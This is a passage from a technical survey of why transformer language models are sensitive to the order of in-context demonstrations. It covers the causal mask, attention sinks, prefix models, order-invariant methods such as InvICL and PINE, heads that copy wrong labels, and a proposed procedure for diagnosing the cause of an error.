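With $\lambda = 0.5$ in both layers of the earlier example, the beginning-of-sequence token has 21% of the total, the demonstrations have 16%, 14% and 12%, and the colon has 36%. The profile is now U-shaped, but only the colon forms its right-hand side. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives the same pattern for even attention over long texts, with influence rising towards the start and an isolated peak at the final token. The residual connection reduces the first demonstration's share from 2.9 times the third's to 1.3 times, and attention that falls with distance can reverse the order. If each step back halves the attention weight,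 the demonstrations have 7%, 12% and 20%.

Herasimchyk and colleagues prove more generally that the mask moves influence towards the start as layers accumulate, while stronger residual connections and encodings that favour recent tokens move it towards the end. The proofs require that a later token never puts more total weight on any opening stretch of the text than an earlier token does. In their averaged attention matrices, at most one comparison in a million broke this rule for ALiBi models, and 0.42% did for RoPE models. Their theory leaves out feed-forward networks and normalisation. For unlimited depth, under assumptions close to those of Wu and colleagues, they find that influence still collapses onto the first token unless the sum of all the $\lambda_l$ stays finite. A residual connection of fixed strength therefore only delays the collapse.

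They compared these predictions with the measured influence of tokens in ten pretrained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. A token's influence is how much a tiny change in its initial vector changes the probability of the predicted next token, averaged over many texts. The distance between the predicted and measured profiles is the average fraction of the text's length that influence would have to move to turn one into the other. Across 30 combinations of models and text collections, this distance averaged 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 for a fixed $\lambda$ of one half, and 0.09 when they estimated each layer's $\lambda$ from the lengths of the model's own vectors. With the estimated $\lambda$, the distance on the main collection ranged from 0.02 for MPT 30B to 0.15 for MPT 7B.

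The attention-only prediction puts nearly all the influence on the first token, so a distance of 0.62 implies that measured influence lies, on average, about 60% of the way through the text and has not collapsed onto the opening. Herasimchyk and colleagues also strengthened or weakened the attention layers' output in six models, and the theory predicted the direction of the change at both ends of the text in all 24 comparisons.

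The good fit doesn't yet explain order sensitivity. The main measurements used 256-token sequences of ordinary web text, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to task performance for future work. In a few-shot prompt, the last tokens belong to the test input and its template, so much of the peak at the end would fall there and not on the last demonstration. Predicting a bias towards one label would require measuring the influence profile over the demonstrations alone, then checking that the model also predicts the label with more influence more often.

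### Comparing causal and prefix models

If the causal mask makes order matter, order should matter less without it. Prefix language models let all prompt tokens attend to one another and apply a causal mask only to the text they generate. Wu and colleagues prove that, with this kind of mask, influence converges on the prefix as a whole, and every token in the prefix keeps some of it.

Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, compared three prefix models with four causal ones. They tested each input with ten demonstrations in 20 random orders. The SST-5 task is to rate the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale. In the table, "accuracy" is the share of test inputs for which the majority answer across the orders was correct. "Order-dependent" is the share of those inputs that the model got wrong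 in at least one order.

| Model | Mask | SST-5 accuracy (%) | SST-5 order-dependent (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) | MMLU order-dependent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | Prefix | 48.9 | 19.1 | 47.8 | 10.0 |
| Flan-T5 11B | Prefix | 36.4 | 6.7 | 53.0 | 11.1 |
| Flan-UL2 20B | Prefix | 55.0 | 10.1 | 53.8 | 9.8 |
| Llama 2 chat 7B | Causal | 49.0 | 55.7 | 47.6 | 23.7 |
| Llama 2 chat 13B | Causal | 48.3 | 58.4 | 53.2 | 19.5 |
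| Vicuna 7B | Causal | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.4 | 24.7 |
| Vicuna 13B | Causal | 50.2 | 54.1 | 55.2 | 18.3 |

The causal models were more sensitive to order than the prefix models on both tasks. The two groups also differ in design, training text and fine-tuning, any of which could contribute to the gap. Low sensitivity to order isn't always a good sign. The least sensitive model on SST-5 was also the least accurate, and a model that is heavily biased towards one answer will give that answer for almost any order of the examples.

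Xiang and colleagues also moved one demonstration through the prompt and compared the vectors of one of its tokens at different positions. In Flan-T5 3B the similarity was typically above 0.90, while in Llama 2 chat 7B it fell as low as 0.55, with the vector at the first position differing most from the others. This supports the idea that the mask makes a demonstration's vectors depend on its position, although the comparison uses the same two model families.

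*Lost in the Middle* removes the difference in training data by comparing two models trained from scratch to recall lists of 64 items in any order. A recurrent network, which processes the list from left to right, usually began with the first item. T5, whose encoder processes the whole list at once, was about equally likely to begin anywhere. The two designs also differ in other ways, but this is better evidence than a comparison of models that were already trained.

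Xiang and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps the mask and fine-tunes the model. One part of the training pulls a demonstration's vectors at early positions towards those that the original model produces when the demonstration comes last. The other part makes the final token's vector similar for all orders of the demonstrations. On SST-5, the share of order-dependent answers in Llama 2 chat 7B fell from 56.6% to 27.1% with the first part alone and to 15.9% with both, while accuracy rose slightly. The 27.1% figure is more informative because the second part trains directly for consistent answers. The mask still prevents a token from accessing information from later ones, although Xiang and colleagues write that their method allows this. The model can only learn what a demonstration's vectors usually look like after several others.

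### Whether the sink favours the first demonstration

Wu and colleagues argue that attention sinks arise from the same structure as primacy. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, a mask that limited attention to nearby tokens still left the sink on the first token, and a prefix mask put sinks on the prefix tokens. In the theorems, paths converge on these same tokens. But a sink is a large weight within one layer, while the theorems concern the product of many layers. A strong drift towards the start doesn't require a sink. In the table of paths, the beginning-of-sequence token reaches 67% after three layers without receiving more than 20% of the colon's attention.

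A no-op sink, as shown earlier, can't change the relative weights of the demonstrations within a head. Across layers it should even reduce primacy. Suppose that a no-op sink takes a share $a$ of the weight at every position, and that each token spreads the rest evenly over the other tokens it can see. If $B$ holds these even weights and $g = 1-a$, two layers with full residual connections give

$$(I + gB)^2 = I + 2gB + g^2B^2$$

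The term $2gB$ gives all three demonstrations equal influence at the colon. The first demonstration's advantage comes entirely from the $B^2$ term, which covers two steps of attention and therefore shrinks with the square of $g$. Its influence is 1.58 times that of the third without a sink, but only 1.07 times with a sink that takes 90% of the weight. This agrees with Barbero and colleagues' view that sinks limit mixing, and with the result that weaker attention moves influence towards the end.

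A sink could itself favour the first demonstration if it took less weight in heads that read early demonstrations than in heads that read late ones. For example, if it took 50% in a head that reads the first demonstration and 90% in a head that reads the third, leaving 50% and 10% for the demonstrations, the first would contribute five times as strongly. The bias would then come from which heads training has left active. The sink token could also belong to the first demonstration and pass on its content, but this is unlikely because different first tokens have nearly identical vectors.

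### Experiments that separate sinks from primacy

*Lost in the Middle* reports the most direct test. In models trained to recall whole lists, disrupting the sinks removed the tendency to begin with the first items and made overall recall worse. Models trained to recall only the latest items were unaffected. The sinks seem to support primacy in the whole-list models, contrary to the calculation above. Either the sinks were not no-ops, or the disruption damaged heads that the models needed for recalling the list. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because overall recall also fell.

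Other evidence shows that primacy can occur without a sink. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* finds the U-shaped influence profile in Qwen2 and GPT-2 networks, with or without RoPE, before any training that could have produced a sink. Herasimchyk and colleagues predicted the profiles of their ALiBi models with all content-based scores set to zero, so that no token had a specially high score, and the predictions were still close to the measured profiles. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports better recall at both ends of the input in Falcon Mamba 7B, which doesn't use softmax attention. The cause may differ there, since such models compress earlier text into a state of fixed size.

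The causal mask makes order matter even without position encoding. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025), which studies related models, overlooks this when it argues that primacy in transformers must come from the training data or the task because position encoding is their only source of information about order. The results from untrained networks are strong evidence against this argument, at least for primacy in influence rather than accuracy.

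Sinks can also disappear while the mask stays the same. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the first-token sink in GPT-2 to a learned bias in the query vectors, the first feed-forward network's effect on the position encoding, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any of these weakened, removed or moved the sink. Su and colleagues describe work in which a learned key bias drew the sink away from the first token. The number of paths is the same in all these cases, so it can't be enough to produce a sink. In the four very small models of *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, sink strength and position bias also varied independently.

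The GPT-2 interventions could test more cleanly whether the sink causes primacy in in-context learning. One could move the sink away from the first token, leave the mask and the demonstrations unchanged, and measure how often the model gives the first demonstration's label. If the sink causes primacy, the model should stop favouring that label, provided that accuracy on prompts with a single demonstration stays the same.

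## Methods that make answers independent of order

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that the order of the film reviews can affect a transformer's answer only through the causal mask and the position encoding. A method that neutralises both should give the same answer for all six orders of the three reviews. Changing only the mask or only the position encoding shows how much the other can make the answer depend on order.

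### How each method treats the film reviews

*Scaling In-Context Demonstrations with Structured Attention* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduces SAICL, which stops demonstrations from attending to one another. Each demonstration attends only to its own tokens and to the test input, while the test input attends to everything. Information from one demonstration ("Two hours I will never get back") can still reach another ("A warm and funny film"), but only through the test input and one layer later. Position encoding applies only within each demonstration, so the demonstrations have no order.

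*Batch-ICL* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) runs the model three times, each time with one labelled review and the test input. At a chosen layer, it averages the three attention outputs at the final colon and inserts this average, which doesn't depend on the order of the reviews, into a fourth run with no demonstrations.

*Rethinking Invariance in In-Context Learning* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that only three masks make the answer independent of order. Each demonstration must attend only to itself, to all the demonstrations, or to all except itself. Only the first mask also prevents the model from seeing a demonstration's label while predicting it, but that mask stops the demonstrations from sharing information. The paper's method, InvICL, lets them share information by including every demonstration twice. The first copy attends only to itself. The second copy of "Two hours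 I will never get back" also attends to the first copies of the other two reviews, and the test input attends only to second copies.

PINE, the method of Wang and colleagues, lets segments of the prompt attend to one another in both directions but keeps the causal mask within each segment. It then replaces the segments' original positions with new ones, ranked by attention computed without position encoding. If the final colon attends most strongly to the review "Two hours I will never get back", PINE treats that review as the nearest one, wherever the user put it. Each segment ranks the others in the same way.

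PEARL, from Chen and colleagues, leaves the model's architecture unchanged. During fine-tuning, a second, smaller network searches for the order of the examples that most increases the model's error, and the model trains on that order. The smaller network is not needed after fine-tuning.

| Method | Mask | Positions | Exactly independent of order | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAICL | Demonstrations separated | Restart in each demonstration | Yes | Fine-tuning; 6.3 times faster with 128 demonstrations |
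| Batch-ICL | One run per demonstration | Restart in each run | Yes | About 300 labelled examples to choose the layer; 26% less running time in one test |
| InvICL | Second copies attend to all other demonstrations | Restart in each copy | Yes | Fine-tuning; up to twice the attention computation, but similar running time |
| PINE | Segments attend to one another | Set by attention | Yes | No training; about 2 times slower with 2 segments and 8 times with 20 |
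| PEARL | Unchanged | Unchanged | No | Fine-tuning; no extra cost afterwards |

### Changing the mask and the positions separately

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) on a mixture of tasks with eight demonstrations per prompt, then measured how often randomly reordering the demonstrations changed the model's answer.

| Version | Answers changed by reordering (%) | Average score |
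|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25 | 43.4 |
| Restarted positions only | 30 | 38.4 |
| InvICL mask only | 10 | 44.8 |
| Both | 0 | 45.1 |

The mask had the larger effect in this model. Replacing it removed more than half of the changes, while restarting the positions alone made the answers slightly less stable. The position encoding can still change 10% of the answers without help from the causal mask. (The zero in the last row follows from the design.)

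Restarting the positions may have lowered the score because tokens in different demonstrations then share position numbers, which Wang and colleagues suspect confuses models. But on a simple regression task, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023) found in *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning* that identical position encodings gave the best results when the test data differed from the training data.

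Wang and colleagues tested newer models, which use RoPE, by asking them to choose the better of two responses to a question. They blocked attention between the responses but left the positions unchanged. The next table gives accuracy on reasoning questions.

| Model | Attention between responses | Better response first (%) | Better response second (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 80.3 | 66.0 |
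| Llama 3 8B | Blocked | 43.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | Ordinary | 62.1 | 54.3 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | Blocked | 60.7 | 44.1 |

Llama's preference for the first response became a preference for the second. This fits Wang and colleagues' view that the causal mask favours early text and RoPE favours late text. But Qwen's preference for the first response rose from 8 to 17 points, when on that view it should have shrunk or reversed. The position encoding can therefore produce a strong bias by itself, but the direction of that bias depends on the model.

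### What demonstrations gain from one another

If accuracy falls when a method stops the model from using earlier film reviews to process later ones, the earlier reviews were probably helping. However, accuracy could also fall because the model was not trained with the new mask, or because putting the reviews in separate blocks creates extra attention sinks.

The two-response test helps to rule out those alternatives. With the responses in random order, Llama 3 8B scored 65.3% on reasoning questions. It scored 55.9% when the responses couldn't attend to each other and 73.4% with PINE, which lets both attend to each other. The model had trained with neither mask, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain why one lowered the score and the other raised it. Extra sinks are also an unlikely explanation, because both responses could attend to the same instructions at the start. But demonstrations such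 as film reviews may gain less from attending to each other, because each review makes sense by itself, whereas choosing between two responses requires comparing them.

Fang and colleagues compared several masks on prompts with demonstrations, again after fine-tuning GPT-2 Large. The table gives average scores over seven groups of tasks.

| Mask | All test tasks | Tasks from unfamiliar domains |
|---|---|---|
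| Ordinary causal | 41.9 | 43.6 |
| Demonstrations fully separated | 38.1 | 42.0 |
| SAICL | 41.4 | 40.8 |
| Prefix | 39.4 | 40.1 |
| InvICL | 42.4 | 48.4 |

Full separation and InvICL both make order irrelevant, but InvICL scored 4.3 and 6.4 points higher. The main difference is that InvICL lets demonstrations use information from one another. Fang and colleagues report that the doubled prompt does not explain InvICL's advantage. InvICL's lead over the ordinary mask on all test tasks is too small to mean much.

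The prefix mask's result is harder to explain, because the mask lets demonstrations share information freely but still did worse than the causal mask. Fang and colleagues attribute this to each demonstration's input being able to attend to its own label, which makes predicting that label trivial. That should matter little here, since the fine-tuning scored only the answer to the test input. The prefix mask also lets words attend to later words in the same demonstration, which is a larger departure from how GPT-2 was originally trained.

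Small networks trained from scratch avoid the problem of unfamiliar masks. Fang and colleagues trained such networks on linear regression with 40 demonstrations and tested them with up to 200. Beyond 40, InvICL had the lowest error, followed by the ordinary mask, the prefix mask and full separation. Regression may depend more than most tasks on combining demonstrations, because the best-fitting line depends on all the points together.

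By contrast, the results for SAICL suggest that letting demonstrations share information improves results little. Cai and colleagues built SAICL on T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, so comparing it with ordinary T5 shows the effect of separating demonstrations that could all attend to one another. Averaging their 14 results for each prompt size gives 50.6 for ordinary T5 and 50.1 for SAICL with 16 demonstrations, and 53.0 and 53.7 with 64. A third method, which encodes every demonstration separately and combines them only when producing the answer, averaged 50.0 with 16 demonstrations and 52.7 with 64. Sharing information in the encoder therefore added at most about one point.

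These experiments may understate how much information SAICL can share between demonstrations. The model scored each candidate label by how probable that label made the test input, so the tokens that linked the demonstrations came from the label, not from the new review. A single word such as "positive" probably can't carry much information.

Batch-ICL improved accuracy over ordinary prompts, even though it prevents demonstrations from sharing information before the averaging. With four demonstrations, average accuracy on five tasks rose from 45.6% to 54.5% in Llama 2 7B and from 55.2% to 58.7% in Llama 2 13B. But the ordinary prompts were a weak baseline, scoring only 29% and 31% on a news task with four labels. Zhang and colleagues also used labelled examples to choose the layer for Batch-ICL, an advantage the ordinary prompts did not have.

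The largest gain, from 40.5% to 66.9% in the 7B model, was on deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. About two thirds of the pairs in that dataset are paraphrases, so always answering "yes" would score about the same. On film reviews with four demonstrations, Batch-ICL beat 65% of the possible orderings of those demonstrations in the 7B model and 71% in the 13B model. Translation quality fell slightly in both models.

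A variant of Batch-ICL averages again at later layers, so each run can use information from the others. With four film reviews, ten rounds of averaging raised accuracy from 58.8% to 67.8% in the 7B model and from 70.2% to 76.3% in the 13B model. On a task of judging whether one sentence implies another, a few extra rounds made almost no difference. These figures are upper limits, because Zhang and colleagues used the correct answer to choose the best layer for each test input.

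Sharing information between demonstrations therefore appears to help on some tasks, but the size of the gain varies widely. Where it does help, the causal mask gives most of the gain to later demonstrations. InvICL suggests that the gain is possible without order sensitivity, since every demonstration can use all the others.

### Sorting demonstrations under a causal mask

Could an ordinary model avoid order sensitivity by first sorting the demonstrations into a standard order? Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025), in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, studied a simplified version of this task. The model receives a shuffled sequence $Y_P$ and the matrix $P$ that describes the shuffle, and must recover the original sequence

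$$Y = P^{-1} Y_P$$

They proved that a causal transformer made only of attention layers can't do this at any depth. For any choice of weights and any $P$ that moves at least one item, the model fails to recover at least one sequence.

This is because undoing a shuffle always requires moving some item to an earlier position. To sort the film reviews alphabetically, for instance, the model would have to move "The whole cast is superb" ahead of "Two hours I will never get back". The second position would then have to hold the content of the third, which the mask hides from it. Without the mask, two layers are enough.

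Two layers are also enough, even with the causal mask, if blank "scratch" tokens are added after the sequence. Each scratch token can attend to the whole sequence and copy the item that belongs in its place, so the sorted version appears at the end of the input. The second copies in InvICL work similarly, because they give each demonstration a later position from which it can attend to all the others. In an ordinary prompt, the tokens of the test input might also serve as scratch space.

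The theorem does not prove that causal models must be sensitive to order. A single layer without position encoding can average the labels at the final colon and get the same result whatever their order, without sorting anything. The proof also leaves out feed-forward networks, and the positive results show only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

### Training against the hardest order

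PEARL leaves the mask and position encoding unchanged, so its results show how much training alone can reduce order sensitivity. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 13 tasks and tested it on four others, trying every order to find the worst one for each input. The table gives average word-overlap scores against the correct answers.

| Demonstrations | Ordinary training, average order | Ordinary training, worst order | PEARL, average order | PEARL, worst order |
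|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.3 | 49.4 | 62.9 | 56.4 |
| 3 | 57.8 | 38.3 | 63.1 | 46.9 |
| 4 | 59.7 | 30.6 | 63.1 | 39.6 |

With four demonstrations, PEARL reduced the gap between the average and the worst order from 29.1 to 23.5 points. Training on randomly shuffled demonstrations reduced it to 25.9, but partly by lowering the average score, and the worst-order score was only 31.8. Training therefore affects how strongly a model responds to order, but about four fifths of the gap remained with PEARL. Some of the remaining gap again arises because the worst order is picked from all possible orders.

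PEARL also helped on longer prompts, although its training used only five demonstrations. With 64 demonstrations, it raised the average score from 68.1 to 70.4.

### The cost for current models

The most recent model in these experiments is Qwen2.5 72B, from 2024. With ordinary attention, its accuracy at choosing between two responses to reasoning questions was 93.7% when the better response came first, 76.0% when it came second, and 85.5% when the order was random. With PINE, its accuracy was 91.3% in either order, which was higher than ordinary attention's average but lower than its accuracy with the better response first.

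PINE's benefit was less clear with more segments. When Llama 3 70B answered questions from retrieved documents, PINE raised average accuracy by 1.2 points with 10 documents but lowered it by 2.0 points with 20 documents. Wang and colleagues suggest that ranking documents by attention becomes less reliable when there are more of them. They did not test PINE on demonstrations.

Exact methods have been tested on demonstrations only with models released up to 2023, such as Llama 2, so nobody has measured how much performance a 2026 model would lose. Separating demonstrations without fine-tuning can greatly reduce performance, as it did for Llama 3.1 8B with many small blocks. Exact methods also remove any benefit from a good order, such as the smoother orders that helped GPT-5.2 on geometry.

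## Other causes of the same errors

Suppose a model reads a long list of labelled film reviews and then calls "The plot goes nowhere" positive. Dilution could cause this error, as could a sink whose value vector raises the probability of "positive". The model might also have copied a label that doesn't fit this review, followed one misleading demonstration, or been biased towards the word "positive" before it read any reviews. The last three causes don't require a problem with softmax, though they can act through the same attention heads.

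### Heads that copy wrong labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models prompts in which every label was wrong in a consistent way, such as film reviews with every positive review labelled "negative" and every negative review labelled "positive". With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's average accuracy on 14 classification datasets was 28 points lower with these labels than with correct ones. Random labels lowered it by 15 points, so GPT-J is an exception to Min and colleagues' finding that random labels do little harm.

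The gap usually grew as demonstrations were added, which we would also expect from dilution. But on tasks with more than two labels, the model chose the label implied by the false pattern about twice as often with 40 demonstrations as it did at the start, so it was not just confused.

To find where the error arose, Halawi and colleagues converted the vector at the last position into an answer after each layer. On nearly all datasets, accuracy with correct labels and accuracy with wrong labels began to diverge between layers 13 and 14. Removing the attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy on wrongly labelled prompts from 37.4% to 47.6%, and lowered it on correctly labelled ones only from 65.5% to 64.5%. Removing the later feed-forward networks had almost no effect. In the larger GPT-NeoX, removing the late heads did not improve accuracy.

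They then searched for individual heads that look up demonstrations of the same class as the test input and copy their labels. Let $\alpha_i$ be the weight that a head gives to the label of demonstration $i$, and let $C$ be the number of possible labels. The head's score is

$$\text{PM} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{same class}} \alpha_i \;-\; \frac{1}{C-1} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{other classes}} \alpha_i$$

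For example, if a head at the final colon of the film-review prompt gives 40% of its weight to the "negative" label and 10% to each "positive", its score is 0.2. This head helps when the labels are correct. If all the labels were swapped, the head would still attend to the same demonstration and copy "positive".

Removing the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap. Removing random heads barely helped. The scores came from a toy dataset of objects and categories, so the heads' role carried over to other tasks. When half the labels were wrong, removing the five heads closed only 15% of the gap. Other components must therefore contribute, and *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports two further groups of heads that help process false demonstrations.

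Correcting the labels is the simplest test for this cause. It barely changes the prompt's length, order or separators, so a copied error should disappear but an error caused by layout should remain. A wrong answer that appears nowhere in the prompt is also evidence against copying. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) similarly points out that copying heads can't explain how a model finds a correct label that no demonstration contains.

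### One demonstration against the rest

Real prompts are more likely to contain one bad demonstration than a full set of them. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) tested this case with two tasks that models could not do reliably without demonstrations. In one, the model sees sums such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and must work out whether the question mark means plus, minus or times. In the other, it learns what made-up words mean. The researchers changed one demonstration to follow a different rule, such as "7 ? 2 = 5" among additions, and tested this change at each position.

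One such change lowered accuracy by 16 points on average, and by up to 58, across four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy still fell with eight demonstrations, seven of which followed the correct rule. When the change made a model's answer wrong, the new answer followed the false operator 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% of the time in Llama-3.2-3B. Two wrong operators were possible, so choosing between them at random would give 50%.

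This is difficult to explain by dilution alone. A head that spread its weight evenly over eight demonstrations, one of which followed a false rule, would push towards the correct rule seven times as strongly as towards the false one. Some heads must give the false demonstration more influence than its share, or later layers must amplify its effect.

Jiao and colleagues looked for both. Their "vulnerability heads", mostly in the early and middle layers, attend strongly to one demonstration and change their output a lot when that demonstration changes. Their "susceptible heads", mostly in late layers, are those whose support for the correct rule over the false one drops most. The next table shows the relative change in accuracy on the altered prompts when the researchers disabled 5, 8 or 10 heads of each type.

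| Model | Vulnerability heads (%) | Susceptible heads (%) | Random heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +1.6 to +8.5 | +8.2 to +10.3 | −4.7 to −0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.9 to +1.9 | +1.6 to +1.9 | −4.2 to −0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 to +11.1 | +0.9 to +4.3 | −4.4 to −0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.0 to +4.6 | +1.3 to +2.0 | −4.9 to −0.9 |

The average gain across the 24 combinations was 3.9%, and only two reached the gain of over 10% given in the paper's summary. Even those two gains were at most about 9 percentage points, because these models scored no more than 88% on this task without the false demonstration. The identified heads therefore explain part of the error, and more of it in some models than in others.

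In Qwen3-4B, the two tasks shared 10 of the 20 most susceptible heads but only four of the 20 most vulnerable ones. The late heads may therefore handle conflicts in a fairly general way, while the early heads depend more on the task.

Conflict and layout can also act together. The harm from a false demonstration depended on its position, and disabling vulnerability heads reduced the variance between positions by 12% to 23%. In such cases, the demonstration's content supplies the wrong answer, and its position affects whether the model adopts it. If conflict is the cause, correcting the false demonstration should remove the error. Moving it without changing its content shows how much position contributes.

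### Answers the model already preferred

A model can also favour an answer because of its training text, as GPT-3 did with "book" over "artist". This preference is the same across prompts, so it can be mistaken for the constant effect of a sink. It doesn't explain the results on wrong labels, because Halawi and colleagues corrected for it. For tasks with two labels, they counted an answer as right if the correct label was more probable than its median across the dataset, which cancels any fixed preference for one word.

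Removing the demonstrations shows whether the bias exists without them. A more specific test replaces the labels with made-up words, such as "foo" for positive and "bar" for negative, then swaps them. If the model predicts "foo" too often both before and after the swap, the bias is towards the word itself. If it switches to predicting "bar" too often, the bias is towards whichever word marks positive reviews, and the cause is in the demonstrations or how the model processes them.

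Made-up labels also remove useful knowledge. Halawi and colleagues tested prompts with wrongly labelled demonstrations and found that the model's intermediate layers predicted film-review sentiment better than chance when the labels were "Positive" and "Negative", but not when they were "A" and "B". Accuracy may therefore fall with made-up labels for reasons unrelated to bias, so only the direction of the errors is informative about bias.

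Changing a sink can improve answers even without demonstrations. In *ZeroTuning*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2025) rescaled the first token's attention weight in selected heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which raised zero-shot accuracy on film reviews from 73.2% to 91.6%. They suggest that the model had attended too much to isolated negative words, and that more weight on the first token evened out its attention to the rest. But within each head, the change only scales the other tokens' contributions by the same factor, which could also offset a preference for one label. They chose the heads and the scaling factor with labelled examples, and report that the method can't correct mistakes the model is confident about.

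An error that changes with the sink's weight may still originate in pretraining. Attributing an in-context error to the sink also requires showing that the error depends on the demonstrations.

### A procedure for finding the cause

The following proposed procedure combines published methods, but nobody appears to have applied all of its steps to the same error. It starts from a longer version of the film-review prompt, with 20 positive and 10 negative demonstrations in mixed order, all correctly labelled, and a model that answers "positive" too often.

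To show the direction of the errors, the procedure uses many test inputs, half of them positive. For each one, it records $\log(p_{\text{positive}}/p_{\text{negative}})$. If $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the averages for positive and negative test inputs, then

$$b = \frac{m_+ + m_-}{2}, \qquad s = m_+ - m_-$$

The bias $b$ is above zero if the model leans towards "positive" regardless of the review. The separation $s$ is small if the model barely distinguishes good reviews from bad ones.

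1. **Use fewer demonstrations at the same length.** Keep 10 positive and 5 negative demonstrations in their places and replace the others with neutral text. *More Documents, Same Length* (2025) applies this idea to retrieved documents.
2. **Lengthen the prompt with neutral padding.** Yuan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues have done versions of this with demonstrations. As a control, repeat the run with the padding hidden from attention.
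3. **Swap the first demonstration.** Replace it, if positive, with a negative one of the same length, then do the same at other positions. Jiao and colleagues did something very similar when they changed one demonstration at a time.
4. **Set the sink's value vector to zero.** Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, did this in two Qwen3 models, but measured general benchmark scores and not the direction of in-context errors.
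5. **Rescale the scores of one head.** Multiply all its attention scores by 1.5, then repeat for other heads. Nakanishi scaled the scores in every head of a trained model, while Han and colleagues changed only the first token's weight, one head at a time and mostly without demonstrations.

The next table shows what each hypothesis predicts if it is the only cause. "Sink" means the sink's value vector pushes towards "positive", and "conflict" means one demonstration outweighs the rest.

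| Step | Dilution of the test input | Sink | Copied labels | Conflict | Pretrained preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fewer demonstrations, same length | $s$ stays low | $b$ unchanged | $b$ falls | $b$ falls only if the dominant demonstration goes | $b$ unchanged |
| 2. Neutral padding | $s$ falls further | $b$ falls as the sink loses weight | Little change | Little change | $b$ unchanged |
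| 3. Swapped demonstration | $s$ stays low | $b$ unchanged | $b$ falls slightly at any position | $b$ falls sharply at one position | $b$ unchanged |
| 4. Sink's value vector set to zero | Little change | $b$ disappears | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| 5. Scores of one head rescaled | $s$ rises if the head favours the test input | $b$ rises if the sink has the top score | $b$ rises in copying heads | $b$ rises in heads that favour that demonstration | Little change |

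The first two rows assume that the neutral text gets about as much attention per token as the demonstrations. If it gets much less, replacing demonstrations with it leaves more attention for the test input, and adding it as padding takes little attention from the rest of the prompt. One should therefore measure the attention weights in both steps.

The fourth step requires care in choosing the heads. When Fu and colleagues zeroed the first token's value vector only in heads that gave that token over 75% of their attention weight, Qwen3-8B's average score on nine benchmarks stayed at 70.4. Zeroing it in every head lowered the average to 64.1 and accuracy on MMLU from 75.4% to 50.3%. They call the loss negligible, which is a better description of the result for the 14-billion-parameter model, whose average fell from 66.9 to 65.9, than of the result for Qwen3-8B. The first token's value vector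 evidently still matters in heads with weaker sinks. This agrees with the bound from Fesser and colleagues, which requires the value vector to be short only when the sink takes nearly all the weight.

A high weight on the first token also does not reliably show that a head is inactive. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) found that model families other than Llama and GPT-2 need different measures of inactivity. It would be safer to zero the value vector in strong-sink heads first and in the remaining heads separately. If $b$ disappears only when $s$ collapses as well, the intervention has probably damaged the model.

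Zeroing the value vector can't detect every effect of a sink, because the sink's weight $a$ still weakens what the head writes from the other tokens. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a study of a different kind of model, also changes the sink's score separately, by adding $\log \eta$ to it. The sink's weight then becomes

$$a' = \frac{\eta a}{\eta a + 1 - a}$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the sink's weight falls to 47%, and the other tokens' contribution grows about fivefold. If the error occurs because the sink suppresses a useful head, this change should help, but zeroing the value vector should not. Simply removing the sink pattern may not help either. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that removing it brought no improvement in models that process several kinds of input.

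Rescaling a head in the fifth step disrupts the model less than disabling it. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that disabling induction heads easily broke Llama-3.1-8B, and it is hard to learn much about the original error from a broken model.

Several causes may also combine. For instance, a model might prefer "positive" from pretraining, while a sink weakens the heads that would otherwise use the demonstrations to correct this preference. Lowering the sink's score would then reduce $b$, but zeroing its value vector would leave $b$ unchanged.

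## Gates and learned sink terms, and their effect on in-context errors

An ordinary attention head can keep its output near zero only by putting its weight on a real token with a short value vector. Models can avoid relying on such a token by adding an extra term to the softmax denominator or by multiplying the head's output by a gate, a learned factor between zero and one. If first-token sinks cause in-context errors, models with either change should make fewer of these errors.

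### An extra term in the denominator

With the extra term, the attention weight on token $j$ becomes

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{z} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The version Miller proposed in 2023, known as "off by one" softmax, sets $z$ to zero, so the extra term is 1. In gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI, each head learns its own $z$ during training.

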